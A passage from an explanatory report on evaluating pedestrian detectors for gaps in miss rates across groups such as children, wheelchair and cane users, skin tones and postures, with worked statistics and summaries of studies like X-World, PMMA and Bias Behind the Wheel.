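| Children at night | 25 | 10 | 40% | 21–61% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 3–5% |

Splitting the results only by age would show a miss rate of 13 percent for children, and splitting them only by light would show 6.8 percent at night. If being a child and being in the dark each added 2 points to the rate for adults by day, the miss rate for children at night would be 6 percent. It is 40 percent, so most of it comes from the combination.

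Groups shrink quickly as more traits are used to define them, which makes accuracy hard to measure. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and only 6 were also Hispanic. A system that made no errors on those 6 could still have an error rate of 39 percent on such patients in general. Evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into "other", which again hides any failures.

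Herlihy and colleagues propose using data from related groups to help estimate each group's score. They start with the raw scores and fit a model in which each score is the sum of a common baseline, separate effects for race, age, gender and a few medical factors, and an extra term for each specific combination. A penalty pushes these effects towards zero unless the data support them, and groups with more people have more influence. With no penalty the model returns the raw scores, and with a very large one it gives every group the same score. The researchers choose a penalty in between by checking predictions on held-out data.

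Tests of the method used repeated samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, so the estimates could be compared with the rates in the full data. For groups of 25 or fewer, the estimates were much more accurate than raw scores, and the confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower while remaining reliable. But the method improves average accuracy across many groups by pulling extreme scores towards the rest. If a detector fails on one small group and does well on all related ones, this adjustment could hide the failure. The estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to collect more data, but they are a poor basis for declaring a particular group safe.

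A wide interval also doesn't show that a system treats groups equally. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients the system missed, but they attribute this to samples too small to show whether a difference exists.

### Testing many groups

The more groups an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector does equally well on 20 groups, and the test for each group has a 5 percent chance of showing a gap that isn't there. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

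The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each group must pass at the 0.25 percent level. The zero-miss bound for each group then becomes about 6/n, which doubles the number of encounters needed. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) includes the correction in its estimates of how many frames a test of driving perception needs. Testing two subsystems, each on its own images, multiplies the total number of frames by about 2.5.

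The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. That tradeoff is reasonable before publicly accusing a product of failing a group, but not when a developer is screening for dangers, because missing a real failure then does more harm than rechecking a false alarm.

Worst-group accuracy has a similar problem. If 20 groups of 20 people all have a true miss rate of 10 percent, there is about a 59 percent chance that at least one will have a measured miss rate of 25 percent or more. An evaluator who identifies the worst group should therefore test it again on new people before reporting its accuracy. Homeyer and colleagues go further and recommend testing each finished system only once on a given test set.

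Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even tiny gaps become statistically significant. With the group sizes in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a difference of half a percentage point between miss rates near 10 percent would be highly significant. The paper therefore also reports Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of people. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate averaged over eight detectors was 6.8 points higher for people with aligned legs, and h was 0.16, below the 0.2 that the paper treats as a medium effect. But a gap of 6.8 points means that a car would miss 68 more people in every thousand, which is easier to judge than h.

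### Groups that differ in distance, size or light

A gap in accuracy between two groups can come from another difference between them, which statisticians call a confounder. Some studies have found that detectors miss children more often than adults, but children also appear smaller in the image. In this invented test, a detector's miss rate depends only on a person's size in the image.

| | Large in the image | Small in the image | All |
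|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 16 of 800 missed (2%) | 40 of 200 missed (20%) | 5.6% |
| Children | 6 of 300 missed (2%) | 140 of 700 missed (20%) | 14.6% |

The raw gap is 9 points. It disappears with stratification, which compares people within each size class. Matching, which pairs each child with an adult of the same size in the image, has much the same effect.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The raw gap shows how much more often this detector misses children than adults under the test conditions, which a regulator needs to know. The stratified gap shows whether it misses a child more often than an adult who looks equally small in the image, which helps an engineer find the cause. The stratified gap also depends on what the evaluator matches on. Children may look small in these images because they stood further away or because they are short. Matching on distance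 removes only the first effect, while matching on size in the image removes both, even though children are also shorter than adults on real streets.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, compare groups by weighting. In the invented test, their method would weight all 2,000 people so that 30 percent were large and 70 percent small, as among the children. The weighted miss rate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.6 percent, the same as the children's, so size explains the whole gap. They recommend reporting a weighted rate like this alongside the ordinary group results.

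Pfohl and colleagues also show how each figure can mislead. Even the best possible model will usually score differently on groups whose data differ, so a raw gap doesn't prove that the developer did something wrong. A weighted gap of zero doesn't rule out a mistake by the developer, though. If a detector misses 20 percent of small people, weighting can't show whether its training images included too few of them or whether no detector could do better. The study used simulated data and predictions of income and insurance from US census records, so its results apply to street images by analogy.

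Neither figure is reliable if a person's chance of being included in the data depends on the outcome. At night, for example, annotators may overlook the same people that the detector misses. Those people are then left out of the count, so the measured miss rate is too low.

Evaluators can reduce confounding when they collect the images. Barocas and colleagues describe three approaches:

- Sample people and conditions as they occur in real use. The gaps then reflect what people will experience, but their causes stay tangled.
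- Hold other factors constant, for example by filming only in daylight. This isolates the group difference in daylight and hides any that appears only in the dark.
- Cover a range of distances and lighting for every group. This gives the most conclusive evidence and costs the most.

Analysis can't separate the effects of two conditions that always occur together. If every wheelchair user in a test appears in the same sunny car park and nobody else does, any errors could be due to the wheelchair or the car park. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* had enough overlap in its data to check one confounder, a person's size in the image. It repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, and the average gap for leg position changed by only 0.11 points. Size therefore doesn't explain that gap, although lighting or occlusion still might.

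### Publishing the results

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card, a one- to two-page document that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model and its intended use, the factors that might affect performance, the metrics and thresholds, the test and training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. The results section reports performance for individual groups and for intersections of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

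"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The card lists four error rates by age and gender at a threshold of 0.5. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups. The program also missed real smiles more often in men as a whole than in women.

The card lists the factors likely to matter separately from those the developers tested. Skin type appears in the first list but not the second, because no public smile dataset recorded it. A card for a pedestrian detector could likewise list wheelchair use as relevant but untested, so that buyers would know not to rely on the average for wheelchair users. Where the developers have tested the group, the card can show the worst group's result beside the average. For the invented night-time test, it would list a miss rate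 of 3.7 percent overall and 40 percent for children at night, with an interval of 21 to 61 percent based on 25 children.

Model cards have since spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads. That gives developers some reason to write a card, but not necessarily to report poor results for particular groups. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they suggest outside audits as one of several additional checks.

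## Simulated and staged tests with wheelchair and cane users

In 2013 a transport ministry asked Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, to test programs that decided whether an automated vehicle at an intersection should proceed, stop or turn. She tested them on footage of a friend who moves backwards in a wheelchair by pushing with their feet. Every program decided to proceed, which would have run the friend over on a real street. The developers said they only needed more data about people in wheelchairs, and added it. When Treviranus repeated the test, the programs made the same decision with greater confidence.

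Treviranus gives this account in a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026). Her earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), describes the friend, who has cerebral palsy and travels faster than most pedestrians. Strangers at intersections sometimes grab the wheelchair and push it back onto the pavement. The article warns that automated vehicles may not understand such people either, but doesn't mention the test.

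Treviranus calls the story an anecdote. She has published no data with it, so outsiders can't check which programs she tested, how many clips she used or how confident the programs were. She also says that people often retell it inaccurately, and the versions in print do differ. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2018 post in which she presumes that the programs predicted the wheelchair would go in the opposite direction, because most wheelchairs would. *Addressing disability and ableist bias in AVs*, from the disability rights group DREDF, describes a single system that also "failed to recognize her as a person". If Treviranus is right about the cause, the programs detected a wheelchair but mispredicted its path, which a pedestrian detector's miss rate wouldn't reveal.

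Her explanation also accounts for the growing confidence. Suppose a program has processed footage of n wheelchairs, all moving in the direction they face, and estimates the chance that the next one will do the same by a standard formula, (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 10 wheelchairs the estimate is 92 percent, and after 1,000 it is 99.9 percent. The extra footage raises the program's confidence but doesn't help it with someone who moves backwards. A program that measured the wheelchair's movement over several frames could avoid the mistake, but whether the 2013 programs did so is unknown.

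Whittaker and colleagues conclude that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. That seems too strong, since footage of people moving backwards would itself be additional data. But somebody has to think of collecting it, and people move in many unusual ways.

In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus objects that the systems meant to certify AI as ethical treat harms to outliers as statistically insignificant or "merely anecdotal". She has a point, because one reproducible failure is enough to show that a system fails somebody, however rare such people are. But others can't reproduce this one, and even if they could, it wouldn't show how often detectors miss wheelchair users in general.

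### The shortage of images

Measuring accuracy on wheelchair users takes many pictures of them, and driving datasets contain few. *X-World*, a 2021 paper by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, describes people with disabilities as "poorly represented" in large computer vision datasets. Elsewhere it calls them "entirely absent", which is an overstatement because the nuScenes labels already included some wheelchair users.

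Cars that record street scenes rarely pass a disabled person, and far more rarely pass one in a dangerous situation, such as crossing an unlit road at night. Recruiting people with particular disabilities is expensive, and privacy concerns often stop researchers from sharing what they film. Whittaker and colleagues quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who suspects that the people who train these systems may themselves fail to recognise wheelchair users. In that case, adding images would not be enough, because some of the labels would be wrong.

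A few specialised image collections existed before the recent tests or appeared alongside them. One has about 17,000 images from inside a hospital, and another has about 2,800 images that its creators haven't released. To get more images, researchers have simulated disabled pedestrians, staged scenes with volunteers and searched the internet.

### Detectors that have seen few wheelchairs

For the first large test, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It had no disabled pedestrians, so they designed 28 models of wheelchairs and canes for its pedestrians to use. They also adjusted how the pedestrians move, so that a blind pedestrian taps a cane or sweeps it from side to side. A simulator can stage near-collisions without endangering anyone, and it labels every pixel automatically.

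Virtual cameras on a car and on pedestrians recorded 40 hours of travel through five towns, in six combinations of weather and light. The researchers kept 72,000 images, which show 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 in wheelchairs and 25,575 with canes. Wheelchair users make up about 8 percent of the pedestrians, enough to measure accuracy on them separately.

The researchers tested two versions of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also traces each object's outline. One was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other on the Cityscapes street scenes. The researchers scored both versions on each group of people separately, ignoring the other groups, then trained them further on simulated images and scored them again.

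They also collected 383 real images, mainly from YouTube videos. The images show 1,494 pedestrians, including 264 who use wheelchairs and 209 who use canes. The table gives average precision (AP) for each group.

| Training images | Test images | No mobility aid | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Cityscapes | Simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
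| COCO and simulated | Simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Cityscapes and simulated | Simulated | 63.0 | 31.5 | 48.0 |
| COCO | Real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |
| COCO and simulated | Real | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| COCO and real | Real | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| COCO, simulated and real | Real | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

Without further training, both versions did far worse on wheelchair users than on people without mobility aids. The gap also appeared on real photographs, so the simulator's graphics can't fully explain it.

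The Cityscapes version scored close to zero on wheelchair users. Cityscapes labels wheelchair users as "riders", so a network trained on it learns not to classify them as "person". This probably contributed to the low score, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss it. After further training on simulated images, this version performed as well as the COCO one, which suggests that its weakness came from the training data rather than the network's design.

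Cane users scored higher than people without aids in the real images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that cane users tend to be alone and near the centre of the pictures. Matching on size and position would reduce this kind of confounding.

The combined score after simulated training hides how poorly the model does on wheelchair users. The COCO version's overall AP was 59.6, and its AP for vehicles was 59.2. If the overall figure is the mean of the person and vehicle classes, as is usual, the AP for all people was about 60. That is close to the 62.8 for people without aids and almost twice the 31.3 for wheelchair users.

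A detector can get a low AP for outlines even when it finds the person. X-World labels the wheelchair and its user as separate objects, and the chair hides part of the body. Suppose the visible part of a person covers 3,000 pixels and the chair covers 2,500. If the detector outlines both together as one person, the overlap is 3,000 / 5,500, or about 0.545. That passes the loosest overlap requirement, 0.50, but fails the other nine in the average, which start at 0.55. The detector would get a very low score for this person, even though a car could easily have braked for them. Cases like this may explain some of the gap between the groups, but AP alone can't show how much.

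### Training on wheelchair images

Simulated training more than tripled the COCO version's score on wheelchair users in the simulator. But its score on people without aids rose by more points, so the gap between the two grew from 21 points to 31.5, even though the ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.0. Whether training made the detector fairer depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap or the ratio.

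The improvement didn't carry over to real streets. After training on simulated images alone, the COCO version's score on real wheelchair users fell from 22.5 to 5.1, and its scores for the other groups also fell sharply. Training on real images raised the wheelchair score to 28.2, and adding simulated ones raised it to 30.3. These gains came with a drop of about ten points for people without aids, although the retrained versions also had to distinguish finer categories, which is harder.

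Even inside the simulator, training worked much better for familiar wheelchairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a version to distinguish eight categories, including wheelchair users, and tested it in towns it hadn't seen. It scored 38.0 on wheelchair users. New weather barely changed that score, but it fell to 26.0 when the test used wheelchair and cane designs missing from the training images. The score for people without aids stayed around 64 or 65. Treviranus's friend used an ordinary wheelchair in an unusual way, whereas here only the designs were unusual. In both cases, examples of typical wheelchair users helped less with atypical ones.

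*PMMA* found the opposite ranking of groups. The researchers filmed volunteers using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a Montreal car park, and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors, all pretrained on COCO, on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. YOLOX, a one-stage detector, had the best overall score.

| Category | AP, YOLOX | AP, range over seven detectors |
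|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user and pusher together | 74.4 | 42.2–74.4 |
| Person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 72.2 | 34.9–72.2 |
| Person in a wheelchair pushed by someone else | 70.8 | 35.9–70.8 |
| Person pushing an occupied wheelchair | 59.9 | 26.3–59.9 |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9 | 37.6–53.9 |
| Person without a mobility aid | 44.1 | 23.1–44.1 |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4 | 8.4–52.2 |
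| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 12.7–44.2 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 4.7–14.0 |
| Mean of the nine categories | 49.5 | 27.8–49.5 |

All seven detectors scored higher on people in self-propelled wheelchairs than on people without aids. A wheelchair hides the legs and changes the outline of the body, which can make a person harder to detect when the training images include few wheelchairs. When they include many, the wheelchair's large, rigid shape and conspicuous wheels become some of the easiest features to recognise.

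The design of the test also helped. PMMA treats a wheelchair and its user as a single object and requires only a box around it, so including the chair is correct, whereas in X-World it would make the outline wrong. The camera hung four metres up, where parked cars and other people block less of the view than they do from a vehicle. The detectors were also trained and tested on the same few wheelchairs, in the same car park, on the same day. X-World's result with new designs suggests they would do worse on chairs they hadn't seen.

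Another dataset shows a similar reversal with more varied pictures. Sharma, Hade and Tian introduced the Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset in 2024 in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*. It has 2,000 images, mostly from the internet, with 5,932 boxes in four categories. The "With Disability" category has 942 boxes and covers people with wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches and canes. All five detectors they trained on the dataset scored highest on this category. YOLOX scored 68.0 on disabled people, 56.4 on children, 52.4 on elderly people and 47.8 on everyone else.

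Sharma and colleagues suggest that regular shapes such as wheelchairs and canes make disabled people easier to recognise. They also say the other categories are vague. One of the researchers labelled people as elderly if they looked 50 or older. A detector that found a 52-year-old man but labelled him "non-vulnerable" would score lower in both categories, whereas people are less likely to disagree about whether someone is in a wheelchair. The lower scores for people without disabilities therefore partly reflect how hard it is to guess someone's age.

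The dataset can't show whether detectors do equally well on wheelchair and cane users, because it puts both in one category. It is also easier than a real street, since the annotators left out people in the background who were too small to categorise. Even so, all five detectors often missed people of every category in dark images. The test set has only 196 images, which would contain about 90 disabled people if they are spread evenly across the dataset.

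PMMA's test set has far more boxes, about 77,000, but they belong to only 52 tracked identities. Those identities represent fewer than 52 people, because volunteers swapped aids between takes and a wheelchair user with a pusher counts as three identities. As with the wheelchair boxes in nuScenes, the number of boxes greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### Cane users labelled as ordinary pedestrians

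PMMA's lowest scores include those for cane users, where no detector scored above 14.0. The researchers found that the detectors often confused cane users with people who had no aid, probably because a cane is thin. The scoring treats this confusion as a complete failure even if the detector located the person, since a box counts only if its category is right.

Suppose 100 cane users and 100 people without aids cross a road. A detector draws a good box around each of the 200, but labels 70 of the cane users as people without aids. Its recall for cane users is 30 percent. Its precision for people without aids falls to 100 / 170, or 59 percent, because the 70 wrong labels count as false alarms. But its miss rate for people is zero, so a car that brakes for any pedestrian would have stopped for all of them.

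This confusion probably also explains part of the reversal in PMMA, because it lowers the scores for both people without aids and cane users. The researchers designed the categories so that others can merge them. Merging all nine into one "person" category and counting the misses within each group would show how many cane users the detectors actually missed.

X-World's results support the milder reading. In the eight-category version, which treated canes as a separate category, the detector scored below 1 on canes in every test and between about 52 and 55 on the people holding them. It was therefore reasonably good at finding cane users even though it was almost useless at finding their canes.

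Even when a detector finds the person, missing the cane can matter. A pedestrian with a long white cane may not see an approaching car and may need longer at the kerb to find the crossing by touch. Software that misses the cane may predict that the person will step aside.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2019 case in which a delivery robot stopped on a kerb ramp at the University of Pittsburgh and kept a doctoral student in a wheelchair from getting off the road. She had to wait in moving traffic, and the company, Starship Technologies, paused its service there. To prevent this, the robot would have had to detect her and also leave the ramp free, because she couldn't step over the kerb.

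Predicting movement is harder still if the software keeps losing track of people. On one PMMA test clip with 35 identities, the detector and tracking program with the best overall tracking score together produced 451 identities. Some of the extra identities may be false alarms, but the researchers attribute the weak tracking to the programs repeatedly assigning new identities to the same people. Each time this happens, the software loses the record of where that person was heading.

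### From research models to cars

These scores don't show what share of wheelchair users a car would miss. That requires a miss rate for each group at the car's own confidence threshold, and the published results don't include miss rates at any threshold. A group with a lower AP will often have a higher miss rate, but a score of 8.9 does not mean that the detector found 8.9 percent of wheelchair users.

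The detectors are also research models trained on public images. Carmakers train on their own recordings, which may include more or fewer wheelchair users. Their cars may also have radar or laser scanners that detect an obstacle even when the camera software misses a person. But a car has to work at night, in rain and when people are half hidden behind parked vans, and it has to recognise wheelchairs that its developers never photographed.

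PMMA's volunteers were graduate students, none of whom uses a mobility aid in daily life. Someone who borrows a wheelchair for an afternoon probably sits and steers differently from a person who has used one for years, and is unlikely to push it backwards with their feet. X-World's real images show disabled people going about their lives, but they come from videos that people chose to post online.

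These tests show that a detector can score reasonably well on people in general and far lower on wheelchair users, and that suitable training images can change this. They don't show whether any car on sale has such a gap. Finding out is urgent because pedestrians with disabilities already have a higher risk of dying in traffic. This requires testing the car itself, with its own sensors, software and brakes. Such tests normally use dummies in place of people, so the results cover only the groups that the dummies represent.

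## Tests of pedestrian detectors on labelled street photographs

Driving datasets already contain photographs of thousands of pedestrians, so researchers can test detectors without filming anyone. They label the apparent age, sex or skin tone of each person annotators have already drawn a box around, then compare how often detectors miss each group. This is cheap, and anyone with the labels can repeat it. But it only works for traits that people can recognise in a small crop of a photograph and that appear often enough to compare. So far researchers have tested age, sex, skin tone and posture this way, but not disability.

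### The first tests

One of the earliest tests, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), used boxes that a public benchmark had already released, drawn by 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs. Brandão labelled 589 people in the photographs as male or female and as child or adult, then scored the boxes again for each group. Children had a higher miss rate than adults with 27 of the 33 methods, including all of the 24 best. Among those 24, the gap averaged 7 percentage points, and the miss rate for children was about 1.4 times the rate for adults. Women had a higher miss rate than men with 24 of the 33 methods, but that gap averaged only 1 point and was not statistically significant.

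The agreement of all 24 methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all tested on the same children. About 41 of the 589 people (7 percent) were children, so a gap of 7 points amounts to roughly three children. The paper's significance test compares methods, so it can't show whether another 41 children would have given the same result.

Brandão also points out that the detector with the smallest gap isn't always the best choice. The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet it found more children than the second most accurate method.

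Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether detection accuracy differed by skin tone. They used BDD100K, a large collection of American street images, and the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. Types 1 to 3 formed the lighter group and types 4 to 6 the darker one. In a first trial, which included people who appeared at any size in the images, even a single annotator labelled the same person differently on different occasions. The researchers therefore kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three online workers labelled each person in the training images, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The researchers labelled the smaller validation set themselves, with 387 people in the lighter group and 100 in the darker one.

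They then scored eight detectors trained on COCO. The table gives the mean AP over the eight.

| Overlap required for a match | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Average of ten requirements, 50–95% | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |

At the usual requirement of 50 percent overlap, there is almost no gap. The detectors seem to have found darker-skinned people about as reliably as lighter-skinned people but drawn less accurate boxes around them. An inaccurate box could mislead software that estimates distance from the position of a person's feet, but this is much less serious than failing to detect the person.

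Even the gap in box quality is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap may still be real, because they saw it with every detector at the strict requirement, and also on the larger training set. Crowding doesn't explain it, since the gap at the strict requirement grew slightly, to 12.5 points, when they left out people who were partly hidden.

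They also did not find that darkness caused the gap. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the gap reversed at night, with strict scores of 53.2 for the darker group and 41.7 for the lighter one. Only 15 darker-skinned people appeared at night, so the reversal may be due to chance. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* nevertheless cites the study as finding 2.8 percent lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. That number matches this detector's gap over all images, day and night.

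Wilson and colleagues also gave darker-skinned people three times as much weight in training. The strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, which narrowed the gap only from 6.3 points to 5.1.

### Eight detectors on four datasets

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, using eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and EuroCity Persons. They treated the day and night images in EuroCity Persons as separate datasets. Four of the detectors were built specifically for pedestrians, and the other four were general detectors that also find cars and other objects.

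Two annotators independently labelled people as male or female and as child or adult, and a third person helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.93. The annotators produced 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from Wilson and colleagues' training set. The test required the usual 50 percent overlap between a detection and a labelled person.

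In later versions of the paper, the detectors' average miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, 1.19 points higher for women than for men, and 0.44 points higher for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people. The first version reported slightly different average gaps for age and sex and a very different one for skin tone. The table shows the first version's miss rates by age for each detector.

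| Detector | Adults | Children | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 6.9% | 28.3% | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 7.9% | 30.8% | 22.9 | 3.9 |
| RetinaNet (general) | 20.9% | 48.9% | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| YOLOX (general) | 26.9% | 53.0% | 26.1 | 2.0 |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
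| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 26.9% | 46.6% | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Brandão's point about choosing a detector also applies here. CSP has the smallest gap but misses half of the children, while Faster R-CNN has the worst ratio but misses the fewest children.

The evidence on children is much stronger than it was in 2019. Every detector missed children more often than adults in all four datasets, and 30 of the 32 differences were statistically significant. Each dataset shows different children, so the datasets replicate one another's results.

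Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, and detectors are known to perform worse on small objects. Size is therefore a likely cause, but measuring how much of the gap it explains would require comparing children with adults who appear equally small.

The gap in miss rate between children and adults was 22.1 points by day and 26.6 at night. Both figures are larger than the overall gap of 19.7 because people are harder to detect at night, and only about 12 percent of the children appeared in night images, compared with about a quarter of the adults. Combining day and night images therefore makes the detectors look better on children than they are. It is less clear whether darkness itself widens the gap. Only about 70 children appeared at night, so a single detector's miss rate for them has a margin of error of about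 11 points.

The difference between men and women appeared only at night. The first version of the paper reports average miss rates of 20.2 percent for men and 20.0 percent for women by day, and 36.6 and 40.1 percent at night. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, six of them significantly more often, and later versions still report a bias at night. An evaluator who looked only at the overall gap of about 1 point would have concluded that sex made almost no difference.

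### What 591 children do to the average

Of the 20,115 people with age labels, 591 were children, or 2.9 percent. A detector's overall miss rate equals its miss rate for adults plus the children's share times the gap:

0.029 × 20.14 points ≈ 0.6 points

A miss rate 20 points higher for children than for adults therefore raises the overall miss rate by only about 0.6 points. Someone comparing two detectors could easily dismiss a difference that small as noise.

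The first version's figures for Faster R-CNN translate into the following counts.

| | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 1,351 | 6.9% |
| Children | 591 | 167 | 28.3% |
| Everyone | 20,115 | 1,518 | 7.5% |

If the detector had found children as reliably as adults, it would have missed about 41 of them instead of 167, and its overall miss rate would have been 6.9 percent. If it had missed all 591 children, its overall miss rate would have been 9.7 percent, and it would still have ranked second of the eight detectors, behind Cascade R-CNN at about 8.6 percent.

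The overall miss rate of 7.5 percent does not limit the miss rate for children, because dividing it by the children's share gives an upper bound of more than 250 percent. The bound would fall below 100 percent only if the overall miss rate were below 2.9 percent, and none of the eight detectors came close.

### The headline about skin tone

The first version of the paper had a title about dark-skinned people and reported that detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for them than for light-skinned people. King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, publicised the result on 23 August 2023 in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Two days later, TNW's *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023) repeated the figure. Both headlines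 are about cars, although the researchers had tested only software on photographs.

The 7.52 points were an average over eight detectors with very different results.

| Detector | Light skin missed | Dark skin missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 30.7 |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 28.0 |
| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% | 3.4 |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% | 1.9 |
| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% | 1.4 |
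| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% | −0.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% | −2.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% | −2.4 |
| Average | 31.1% | 38.6% | 7.5 |

YOLOX and RetinaNet account for nearly all of the average skin-tone gap in miss rate. The average gap over the other six detectors is about 0.2 points. According to the text of the paper's first version, five detectors did worse on dark-skinned people, four of them significantly. Recalculating the significance test from the published miss rates shows that only YOLOX and RetinaNet did significantly worse on dark-skinned people, while Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN did significantly worse on light-skinned people.

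Li and colleagues later renamed the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel* and published it in a journal in 2025. In that version, they report a gap of 0.44 points, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often, and conclude that performance by skin tone is balanced overall. They give no reason for the change.

Correcting the figures for two detectors would have been enough to produce the change between versions. If YOLOX and RetinaNet had had the same average gap as Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, the overall gap in the first version would have been about 0.45 points against light-skinned people. That is very close to the later figure, but it doesn't prove that the figures for these two detectors were what changed.

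The later result also fits better with the 2019 study, which found almost no difference at 50 percent overlap in a separate part of BDD100K. Still, a gap of 0.44 points doesn't prove that detectors treat the groups equally. With 789 dark-skinned people, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 3.6 points for a detector that misses about 30 percent of everyone. A small average gap could also hide an individual detector with a large one, just as the original average hid six detectors with small gaps.

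The press release still gives the old figure without a correction. It also lists the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause, but the study hadn't tested this claim by retraining any detector on different images.

### Posture and hidden legs

Labelling by hand limits how many people a study can include. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* instead computed its labels from the joint positions of people in images from 31 European cities. Besides the gap for people with aligned legs, it found gaps by arm position and by the direction a person was facing. The gaps below are averages over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

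| Group | Compared with | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither elbow sharply bent | At least one elbow sharply bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the back | 6.3 points |

The difference for side views is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. The result for elbows is more surprising, because detectors missed people with straight arms more often even though they were three times as common in the images as those with bent arms. So the larger group in a dataset isn't always easier to detect.

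Hidden body parts made a bigger difference. The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose. A parked car often hides all but the head and upper body of a person behind it. Wheelchairs can also hide the legs, but the dataset doesn't label wheelchair users, so this study can't establish whether the effect is the same for them.

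As with leg position, all these gaps were in the same direction among people more than 110 pixels tall. The gap for elbows grew by about 0.6 points, and the two for side views grew by 1.2 and 1.4 points. This rules out tiny figures as the source of the gaps. If size were the main cause, the gaps should have shrunk, although this isn't quite a comparison at equal size because people in the larger half still vary in height.

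Detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps in this test, but in Li and colleagues' test the four most accurate detectors had the largest gaps for children. Improving a detector's overall accuracy may therefore narrow some gaps but not others.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a small version of YOLOv12 further on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.75, its gap for leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points and its gap for elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3, but the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5.

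### People the photographs leave out

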